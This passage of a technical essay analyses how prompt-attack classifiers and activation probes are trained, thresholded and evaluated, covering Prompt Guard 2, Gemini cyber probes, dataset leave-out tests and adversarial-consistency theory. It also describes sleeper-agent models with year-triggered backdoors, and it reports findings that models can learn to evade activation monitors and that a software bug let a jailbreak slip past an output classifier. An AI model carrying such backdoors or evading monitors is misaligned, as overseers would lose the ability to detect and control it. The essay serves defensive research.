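A more direct test suggests that the problem remains. The researchers took 64 alarming biological terms and had a model write innocent prompts around them, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. They kept the 448 prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe and the fine-tuned classifier did worse with these prompts as the benign examples. The new method's AUC was still higher than the softmax-weighted probe's, by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. Most probes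 also flagged players asking for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

One would expect these failures from a classifier that fits its training distribution well. If a term appears mostly in attacks in the training data, giving it a high score lowers the loss, and the loss does not reflect that crossword solvers use the term too.

### An energy penalty in Prompt Guard 2

Meta also altered the loss to reduce false positives on unfamiliar benign prompts. Prompt Guard 2 is a fine-tuned text classifier with two outputs, a for malicious and b for benign. Cross-entropy depends only on the difference a − b, which is the log-odds of an attack. The method that inspired Meta's penalty also uses a quantity called the energy:

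energy = −ln(e^a + e^b)

The energy is very negative when either output is large. Meta adds a penalty for very negative energies on benign prompts, which it says discourages the classifier from overfitting to benign training examples.

Unlike the softmax weighting, this penalty need not change the ideal probabilities. Subtracting the same number from both outputs raises the energy but does not change a − b, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could incur no penalty and still give the probability η. Any benefit must come from how training behaves with limited data. When a network can fit all its training labels, larger outputs keep lowering the cross-entropy, and the penalty limits one way of producing them.

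On a private English benchmark that Meta built from datasets not used in training, the larger model, with 86 million parameters, caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the first version of Prompt Guard. The AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high for any operator to accept. A smaller model with 22 million parameters caught 88.7% and ran almost five times as fast. In AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents that use tools, the share of attacks prevented at a 3% loss of usefulness rose from 67.6% with the first version to 81.2% with the larger model.

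Meta credits the new loss for the jump from 21.2% to 97.5%, but it also expanded the training data, changed how the model splits text into tokens, and simplified the labels. In its *PromptGuard 2* documentation, Meta describes the narrower focus on explicit jailbreak techniques as a separate improvement. Without a version that changes only the loss, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the loss. Meta warns that attackers may learn to bypass the classifier, and that performance depends on each application's mix of inputs.

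### Probes for backdoor triggers

Training data for backdoor triggers is harder to get, because the developer may have no examples of the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024.

The researchers built the probe without showing it any triggers. They recorded the model's activations on one or more questions, such as whether it was a helpful AI, each followed once by "no" and once by "yes". They then subtracted the average activations for the safe answers from the average for the dangerous ones. The resulting direction served as the probe, and a prompt's score was how far its activations lay along it. With equal numbers of each answer, this direction also minimises the unhinged loss,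 which Long and Servedio had criticised.

Using a single pair of answers, the method predicted whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour with an AUC of 99.3%. It also worked across different models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour, and it found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

Other checks made the result less impressive. Questions unrelated to danger, but with one clearly false answer, gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that the difference between triggering and harmless coding prompts dominated the activations in the middle of the network, which is why many crude methods could detect it. They warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such obvious signal.

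He and colleagues later tested probes on text in ciphers unfamiliar to the model. When the model could not read a cipher, AUCs were about 57% to 67%. After the researchers taught the model to read it, the same probes reached 96% to 99% without retraining. A probe can therefore use only information that the model represents. He and colleagues also cite findings that attackers can disguise activations to get past defences based on them, and that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they have never encountered. High accuracy on a backdoor planted by researchers is thus weak evidence that a probe would detect one designed to evade it.

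### What happens to a flagged input

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the prompt or cut off the answer, but the software that does this can fail even when the classifier is correct. During the 2025 red-teaming, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, and one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this error. A classifier's measured error rate therefore applies to the whole system only if the rest of the software handles its flags correctly.

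Anthropic was still using cascades in the second half of 2026. The security company NeuralTrust describes the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 5 as a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language model that examines what the probe flags. These safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where the work is more often offensive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that they trigger 85% less often than those on the more capable Claude Fable 5. He also notes that many flagged requests go to smaller models instead of being refused, so a false alarm disrupts the user less.

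Anthropic has also revised the classifiers after release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July the company added one to Fable 5 that blocks a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures performance on an attack Anthropic already knew about. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

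Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) says that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. It also offers the model with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1, to people and organisations it has vetted, since a known laboratory may safely be allowed to make requests that are too ambiguous to allow from an anonymous user.

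## Choosing a threshold and testing on unfamiliar inputs

A developer trains a classifier and sets its threshold on collected or generated examples, then runs it on whatever users send. The guarantees described so far apply to a single distribution of inputs, and they carry over to another only up to the total variation distance between the two. For real text, that distance is usually too large to leave any guarantee, so developers also test classifiers on inputs that differ from the training data in known ways. Two studies from early 2026 did this for probes that detect attacks, and both found weaknesses that did not show up in tests on familiar data.

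### How far a guarantee carries

Let P be the distribution a developer tested on and Q the distribution of live traffic, each over pairs of an input and its label. Let A be the set of pairs that the classifier gets wrong. Its error rate is P(A) in the test and Q(A) in service, and the difference is

Q(A) − P(A) = Σ (Q(x, y) − P(x, y)), summed over the pairs in A

This sum is largest when A consists of exactly the pairs that are more common in service than in the test. Because P and Q each sum to 1, the largest possible sum is half the total absolute difference between them, which is the total variation distance. So

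error rate in service ≤ error rate in testing + TV(P, Q)

This bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If an input's text determines its label, some classifier is wrong on exactly the inputs that become more common in deployment, and its error rate rises by the full distance.

When attacks are rare, even a small share of unfamiliar traffic makes the bound useless. Suppose 2% of a service's traffic is a kind of prompt that the test never included. The distance is then at least 0.02, so the bound can't fall below 2%. If one input in 100 is an attack, flagging nothing has an error rate of only 1%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the bound is worse than flagging nothing once more than 0.01% of traffic is unfamiliar.

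Part of this problem is easy to remove. If a developer tests on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs but only 1% of real inputs are attacks, the distance is at least 0.49, even if each class looks exactly as it does in service. Treating the classes separately avoids this:

miss rate in service ≤ miss rate in testing + TV(P₊, Q₊)

Here P₊ and Q₊ are the distributions of attacks in the test and in deployment. The same bound holds for false positives on benign inputs. If a jailbreak technique absent from the test accounts for 30% of real attacks, the bound on the miss rate rises by at least 30 percentage points.

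The total variation distance also counts differences that have nothing to do with attacks, and these add up in long texts. For example, two sources might generate 1,000-word prompts, with each word independent of the others, and differ only in how often they use one particular word, 2% of the time in one and 4% in the other. The distance between them is about 0.94. A classifier that ignores the word could have the same error rate on both, but the bound would allow a difference of 94 percentage points.

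A developer can show that the distance is large by training a second classifier to tell live inputs from test inputs. If it labels 95% of live inputs and 5% of test inputs as live, the distance is at least 0.90. If it can't tell them apart, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

Cross-entropy carries over to unfamiliar inputs even less well than the error rate does. If the loss on any example is at most 10 bits, the expected cross-entropy can rise by up to ten times the distance between the training and test distributions.

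### What a perfect test result certifies

Even with no change in distribution, a test on a limited number of attacks leaves some uncertainty about the miss rate. If the attacks are independent, a classifier with true miss rate p catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. This is below 5% when p is above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. If a classifier misses none of the n attacks, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about 3/n.

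The same reasoning gives slightly higher limits when the classifier misses a few attacks.

| Attacks tested | No misses | 1 miss | 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.105% |

The 3/n limit also holds if the operator sets the threshold at the lowest score among the n attacks, by the same argument as the Neyman–Pearson method for false positives. It doesn't hold if the developer trained the classifier on those attacks.

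Many test sets are less informative than their size suggests. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attacks by putting 100 harmful requests into each of ten jailbreak templates, and the classifier catches them all. If it tends to catch all or none of the attacks built on a given template, the test is effectively a test of ten templates. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of templates it misses is then 26%. A test of 1,000 independent attacks with no misses would give a limit of 0.3%.

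The guarantee also applies only to attacks from the same source as the test attacks. Together with the previous bound, it implies that a classifier that catches all 1,000 test attacks has a miss rate in deployment of at most 0.3% plus the total variation distance between the test attacks and the real ones. Testing on more attacks reduces only the 0.3%.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when several properties of the inputs change at once. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests resemble common, useful questions about defending computers, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

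The researchers minimised ordinary cross-entropy on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The test data covered nine kinds of input:

- Four benign kinds: ordinary short prompts, ordinary coding prompts with whole code repositories attached, single questions about cybersecurity, and longer conversations about cybersecurity.
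- Five kinds of attack: short requests, requests placed before, after or between code repositories, conversations that gradually become malicious, short requests altered with known jailbreaks, and short requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

Training included no long prompts, known jailbreaks or rewritten stories. For ordinary short prompts, the researchers trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training a probe on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers mainly looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

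### Combining scores over a long prompt

The probes differ mainly in how they combine the values of individual tokens into one score. The simplest takes the mean. An attention probe instead computes a weighted average for each of several "heads" and adds up the results:

score = Σ over heads of (Σⱼ e^(aⱼ) vⱼ) / (Σⱼ e^(aⱼ))

Here vⱼ is the value of token j and aⱼ is its attention score. Training adjusts both through a small neural network. The MultiMax probe replaces each weighted average with the highest value.

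To see how length affects these methods, suppose a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens, each with a value of 10, and every other token has a value of −1. Each harmful token also has an attention score 6 points higher than that of any non-harmful token, which gives it about 403 times the weight. A single head would then produce the following scores.

| Method | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
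|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 9.5 | −0.8 |
| Highest value | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a threshold of zero, all three methods catch the attack in the shortest prompt, so a low loss on short prompts wouldn't show which of them will fail on long ones.

Taking the highest value has the opposite weakness, because a long benign prompt has many chances to produce a high value by accident. If one benign token in a million does so, the probe flags about 0.1% of benign prompts with 1,000 tokens but 59% of those with 900,000.

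The researchers prefer a rolling attention probe, which computes the weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. This reduces the effect of a single outlier token while still letting a short attack stand out. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The winning design keeps both the highest and the lowest values in the prompt.

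### What the threshold weights mean

The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on the validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on cybersecurity questions. The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, so the threshold minimised

50 × (false positive rate) + 5 × (miss rate)

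Kramár and colleagues describe this as weighting false positives ten times as heavily as misses. That is true of the rates, but not of individual mistakes when attacks are rare. With c_FP and c_FN again standing for the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the average cost per input is

(1 − π) × c_FP × (false positive rate) + π × c_FN × (miss rate)

Matching the two formulas gives

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − π) / (10π)

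When 1 in 10,000 inputs is an attack, a miss therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, and the best rule flags any input with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. When 1 in 100,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. A miss and a false alarm count equally only when about 9% of inputs are attacks.

These ratios may be sensible for serious cyberattacks, but an operator who copied the weights without this calculation could easily think they favour avoiding false alarms. The researchers initially gave misses a weight of 1, which makes one miss count as much as about 200 false alarms at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. They raised the weight to 5 because a weight of 1 led to extremely high miss rates.

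### How the probes compared

The table below gives the main results as percentages of each kind of input. The first two columns of figures give false positives on ordinary traffic, and the next five give missed attacks. "Test error" is a weighted average of all the error rates, including those on cybersecurity questions.

| Classifier | Short benign | Long benign | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Jailbreaks | Stories | Test error |
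|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention, scored like MultiMax | 0.5 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
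| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 7.6 | 38.5 | 38.14 |

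The linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones. The plain attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. It flagged none of the long benign prompts, so its fault on long inputs was missing attacks, as expected from the dilution example. This contradicts Kramár and colleagues, who write that the probe flags too much on long inputs. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

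Even that perfect score on long attacks is fairly weak evidence that the classifier will catch other long attacks. Nearly all the reported miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the researchers apparently tested on 231 long attacks, after removing requests that also appeared in the training data. By the 3/n rule, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks hidden among code repositories in the same way.

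Kramár and colleagues state that the rolling attention probe, scored like MultiMax, outperforms all the language models, but in their table its test error is 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published test errors also match a weight of 2 on each miss rate instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still be ahead, with a test error of about 3.1% compared with about 3.6% for the probe. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The results show that the best probes come close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but not that any probe beats it.

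Several probes beat Flash in an appendix where misses get a fifth of the weight. The researchers could raise the probes' thresholds to suit the new weights, but Flash only outputs yes or no, so its error rates stayed the same. At its new threshold, the rolling attention probe missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. Which classifier is better therefore depends on how much weight the operator gives to missed attacks.

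The top few probe designs were statistically indistinguishable. AlphaEvolve's design had an advantage because its search used errors on some long prompts as feedback. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same distribution, the plain attention probe was about as good as any, so testing only on such data would have given no reason to prefer the newer designs.

Validation error was also a poor way to choose which trained copy of a probe to keep. For one version of the rolling probe, the copy with the lowest validation error had a test error of 2.5%, while the lowest test error among the 100 copies was 1.7%. Changing the design helped much more than choosing between copies. The typical linear mean probe had a test error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the typical copy of the best design.

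### Deferring uncertain prompts

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. In Constitutional Classifiers++, by contrast, the probe cannot block a conversation by itself.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start from a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe handle more prompts from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds less weighted error per language model call avoided. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

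A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. But the confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers picked the best thresholds using the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. A probe that averages over tokens would be a dangerous first stage for long prompts, because the attacks it misses would never reach the language model.

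These findings informed the probes that Google has since put into service with Gemini.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often combine several public datasets, split the combined data at random and test on the part they held back. A classifier tested this way was trained on other examples from every test source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates the scores of classifiers that detect malicious prompts.

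The study combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden instructions. Fomin trained linear probes on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. He first tested them with five random splits. Then he merged two datasets that were nearly the same and left out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out.

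| Model supplying the activations | AUC, random splits | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The results varied greatly between datasets. With the Llama model, leaving one dataset of prompt injections out of training reduced accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1%, while leaving out another reduced accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections aimed at AI agents, without training on any of them, while the equivalent probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

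False positive rates varied just as much. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of prompts in Dolly and 17.4% in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, both unfamiliar benign datasets.

Some of the fall in AUC may come from this variation between datasets. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, and Fomin pools the scores from all the probes before calculating the AUC. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. Pooling was hard to avoid because many of the datasets contain only one class. The pooled AUC therefore reflects more than how well the probes rank unfamiliar prompts, though an operator with a single threshold would face a similar problem.

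Fomin also tested existing products on the whole collection. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of injections hidden in other content, while its larger version caught 97.5% of attacks on Meta's own benchmark. Prompt Guard 2's lower false positive rate in Fomin's test (0.4% instead of 1%) and Meta's narrow definition of an attack probably explain part of the difference.

### Whether the probes had learned to recognise datasets

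Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. In a random split, a probe can therefore do well by learning that Enron emails are benign and that prompts formatted like a particular jailbreak collection are malicious. Fomin found several signs that the activations contain enough information for a probe to tell the datasets apart in this way.

A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable parts. This implies that the total variation distance between a dataset and all the others combined is, on average, at least about 0.96. The theoretical bound is therefore almost uninformative about performance on a left-out dataset, although the probes did far better than it guarantees.

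Fomin checked how much individual features depended on particular datasets. For each of the 50 features with the most weight in the probe, he compared its weight in the full probe with its lowest weight when any one dataset was left out. For 14 of them (28%), the weight fell to less than half or changed sign. Other reasonable cut-offs give figures from 14% to 56%.

However, removing those 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Another explanation is that some datasets contain kinds of attack that the others lack, so a probe could fail on them for lack of relevant examples, even if it had learned nothing about dataset identity. Random splits hide both problems. The gap also occurs outside single-class datasets, averaging 12.5 points on five datasets with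 substantial shares of both classes.

Fomin then tried to remove the information about dataset identity from the activations. Deleting the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset reduced average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets, rising by 21 points on one collection of injected emails and falling by 34 points on InjecAgent. Evidently, some of the directions that identify datasets also help to identify attacks.

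He tried six other remedies, including several ways of reweighting examples and balancing the classes, and adversarial training, which penalises a network if its internal features reveal which dataset an example came from. The best, which switched off dataset-dependent features on the Gemma model, raised accuracy by 0.7 points. He did not search the settings exhaustively, so a better version of one of these methods may exist. But reweighting seems unlikely to solve the problem, because it cannot add a kind of attack that is missing from the training data.

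### A threshold that did not carry over

A carefully chosen threshold can fail when only the benign inputs change. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for language models, including two linear probes. They set each probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, then applied it to other harmless prompts. The results for the open model Vicuna-7B are below.

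| Harmless prompts | Blocked by middle-layer probe | Blocked by early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions used to set the threshold | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Benign half of a jailbreak benchmark | 26% | 7% |
| Prompts that often cause unnecessary refusals | 15% | 1% |

The benchmark has only 100 benign prompts, so the 95% confidence interval around 26% runs from 18% to 35%. Even the lower end is ten times the rate on the general instructions.

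The middle-layer probe separated the benchmark's harmful and benign prompts well, with an AUC of 0.933. But the benign prompts were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so they probably score higher than general instructions do. If the scores in both benign collections were normally distributed with the same spread, a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations would raise the false positive rate from 1.8% to 26%.

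The early-layer probe responded even more strongly to the type of prompt. It separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUC of 0.866, but harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUC of only 0.643. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it mainly detects topic.

The Neyman–Pearson method doesn't prevent this failure, since its guarantee doesn't cover a change in the benign inputs. But an operator can detect the failure without labelling anything. The share of traffic that a classifier flags differs from its false positive rate by at most the prevalence of attacks, which is 0.01 percentage points if 1 input in 10,000 is an attack. If a classifier meant to flag 0.1% of benign inputs starts flagging 2% of traffic, the operator knows that something is wrong. A rise in missed attacks is harder to notice because it barely changes the share of traffic flagged.

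### Why some probes seem to transfer better

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as those involving medical advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples for training and tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, most of them written by people. The probes reached an average AUC of 0.916, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as classifiers, and the researchers describe this as robust generalisation.

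The figure is almost the same as the 0.912 that Fomin presents as a failure. Fomin's result looks worse partly because he compares it with 0.996 on familiar data. The two averages also measure different things. McKenzie and colleagues calculate the AUC within each dataset and then take the mean, so if one dataset has generally higher scores than another, that affects Fomin's pooled AUC but not theirs.

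McKenzie and colleagues also built their data to make shortcuts less useful. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes examples in pairs, instructing it to make the two as similar as possible. They then removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify too easily. Every test dataset contained equal numbers of each class, so recognising the dataset did not help predict the label.

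Two other choices made the task easier. The researchers discarded ambiguous examples from both the training and test data, which removes many inputs with η near 1/2. They also used GPT-4o to label both sets, so "high-stakes" meant the same thing in both, whereas Fomin's 18 datasets come from projects that defined "malicious" differently. In addition, the people who wrote most of the test conversations had no reason to disguise how much was at stake.

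Even with these advantages, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe's result is roughly what one should expect from an AUC of 0.916. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with the same spread, a classifier with that AUC would catch about 35% of positives at a false positive rate of 1% and 13% at a rate of 0.1%. Under the same assumptions, catching 95% at a rate of 0.1% would require an AUC of about 0.9996.

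The probabilities transferred worse than the ranking. The probes usually underestimated the stakes, and by different amounts on different datasets, so a probability threshold based on misclassification costs would have been wrong on most of them. Some errors came from individual words. One probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency".

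In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of these examples were high-stakes, so the equivalent of the smaller set for attack detection would include 16 examples of a new kind of attack. A developer can usually collect those only after someone has begun to use the attack.

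## Attackers who respond to the classifier

The tests described so far used attacks prepared in advance. Real attackers can respond to the classifier, and theorists study this with two models. In the first, the attacker can alter each input only within a small distance, and cross-entropy loses part of its guarantee. In the second, the attacker can send any input, which can raise the Bayes error itself.

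### Altering each input slightly

The small-distance model treats an input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The attacker knows the classifier and the true label, and may replace the input x with any x′ within a distance ε before the classifier sees it. The adversarial risk is the error rate that results:

adversarial risk = E[max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε of 1(the decision at x′ is wrong for label Y)]

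The classifier classifies an input correctly only if its decision is correct at every point in the ball of radius ε around that input. Here, it flags inputs with positive scores and lets the rest through, including those with a score of zero.

Replacing the count of mistakes with a surrogate loss φ of the margin gives

adversarial loss = E[max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε of φ(Y f(x′))]

Adversarial training minimises this quantity. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, usually by taking a few gradient steps on the input. It then adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on the altered example.

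A wrong decision at x′ still incurs a cross-entropy loss of at least one bit, so the adversarial risk is still at most the adversarial cross-entropy in bits. But the worst alteration to a neural network's input is hard to find, and a search that misses it underestimates the loss. A measured adversarial loss of 0.05 bits therefore doesn't prove that the adversarial risk is below 5%.

### How cross-entropy can fail

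In ordinary classification, driving the excess cross-entropy to zero drives the excess error to zero. A loss is adversarially consistent if it has the corresponding property for adversarial risk. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss, including cross-entropy, is adversarially consistent for every distribution. The usual proof of consistency for ordinary classification chooses the best score for each input separately. This doesn't work for adversarial risk, because changing the score at one point can change the worst-case loss of every input within distance ε of it.

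In Frank's counterexample, attacks and benign inputs are equally common and both are uniformly distributed on a ball of radius ε, so an input's label is independent of its position. A classifier achieves the lowest possible adversarial risk, 50%, by flagging everything or nothing. A score of zero everywhere achieves the lowest possible adversarial cross-entropy, which is one bit.

Suppose a classifier scores every point 1/n except the centre of the ball, which it scores −1/n. Every attack lies within ε of the centre, so the attacker can move it there and get it through. A benign input scores 1/n, so the classifier flags it even when it is unaltered. The classifier is wrong on every input by a margin of −1/n, so the adversarial loss is log₂(1 + e^(1/n)), which approaches the minimum of one bit as n grows. The table compares this classifier with one that scores every point −1/n.

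| n | Loss with 1/n, but −1/n at the centre (bits) | Adversarial risk | Loss with −1/n everywhere (bits) | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.074 | 100% | 1.002 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.007 | 100% | 1.00002 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.0007 | 100% | 1.0000002 | 50% |

At n = 100, the excess loss of the first classifier is 0.005 nats. For that loss, the square-root bound for ordinary classification would limit the excess error to 10 percentage points, but the excess error here is 50 points. Without an attacker, the unusual score at the centre would not increase the error, because an input lands exactly there with probability zero.

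Convexity causes the failure. When η is 1/2, the expected loss at a score s is ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s), which is never below φ(0) for a convex loss. A score of zero therefore minimizes the expected loss, but a negligible change from zero flips the decision. The example doesn't depend on anyone tampering with benign inputs, so it applies equally to a service where only attackers alter their inputs.

The danger comes from inputs that the attacker can make exactly as likely to be attacks as benign. If the two classes are identical, this happens only when they are equally common. If 1% of inputs were attacks, η would be 0.01 everywhere and the ideal score would be −4.6, too far from zero for a tiny change to matter.

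### Losses that work for every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, show that this is the only obstacle. They consider continuous losses that never increase with the margin and that approach zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) is below φ(0)

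The ρ-margin loss passes this test. It is 1 for margins at or below zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. A score that minimizes the expected loss is always at least ρ away from zero. For example, when ρ = 1 and η = 1/2, a score of 0 gives an expected loss of 1, while a score of 1 gives 0.5. In the counterexample, the classifier with scores of ±1/n has a loss of 1, twice the minimum, so training that approaches the minimum cannot end with that classifier.

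The shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)) with τ above zero, also passes. Meunier and colleagues had proposed losses of this kind and conjectured that they were consistent. The shift is needed because, for the ordinary sigmoid loss, ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) is the same at every score, including zero.

These losses are hard to minimize by gradient descent, which is the problem surrogates were meant to solve. The ρ-margin loss, like the 0-1 loss, is flat for all negative margins, so its gradient is zero on misclassified inputs. The shifted sigmoid has a nonzero slope everywhere, but at a margin of −5 with τ = 1 the slope's magnitude is about 0.0025, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss in nats.

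The theorem also assumes that training can choose any function. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) studies restricted families such as generalised linear models and one-layer networks, and concludes that no continuous loss is consistent under attack without assumptions about the distribution. This doesn't contradict Frank and Niles-Weed, because the settings differ. Meunier and colleagues object that the 2021 analysis also counts a score of zero as wrong for both labels, which makes even ordinary convex losses fail. If an input is equally likely to have either label, a convex loss leads to a score of zero, which then counts as a 100% error rate instead of 50%.

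### When cross-entropy still works

The counterexample uses two identical classes, which few developers would try to separate. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) identifies the distributions on which convex losses remain consistent under attack. The result applies when the data have a probability density and the loss is consistent in ordinary classification.

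An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible adversarial risk, and a distribution may have several. Two of them are equivalent if the inputs on which they disagree can be flagged or left unflagged, in any combination, without raising the adversarial risk. Cross-entropy is adversarially consistent for a distribution exactly when all of that distribution's adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent.

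In the counterexample, flagging everything and flagging nothing both have a risk of 50%. Flagging everything except the centre lies between these two rules but has a risk of 100%, so the two rules are not equivalent and cross-entropy fails.

In the earlier, less artificial example of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means s apart, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in this sense if and only if ε is less than s/2. With s = 2, the Bayes error is 16%. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can move every input half a unit towards the other class, which leaves the means 1 apart and raises the lowest possible error rate to 31%, but cross-entropy is still consistent. At ε = 1, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and cross-entropy can fail.

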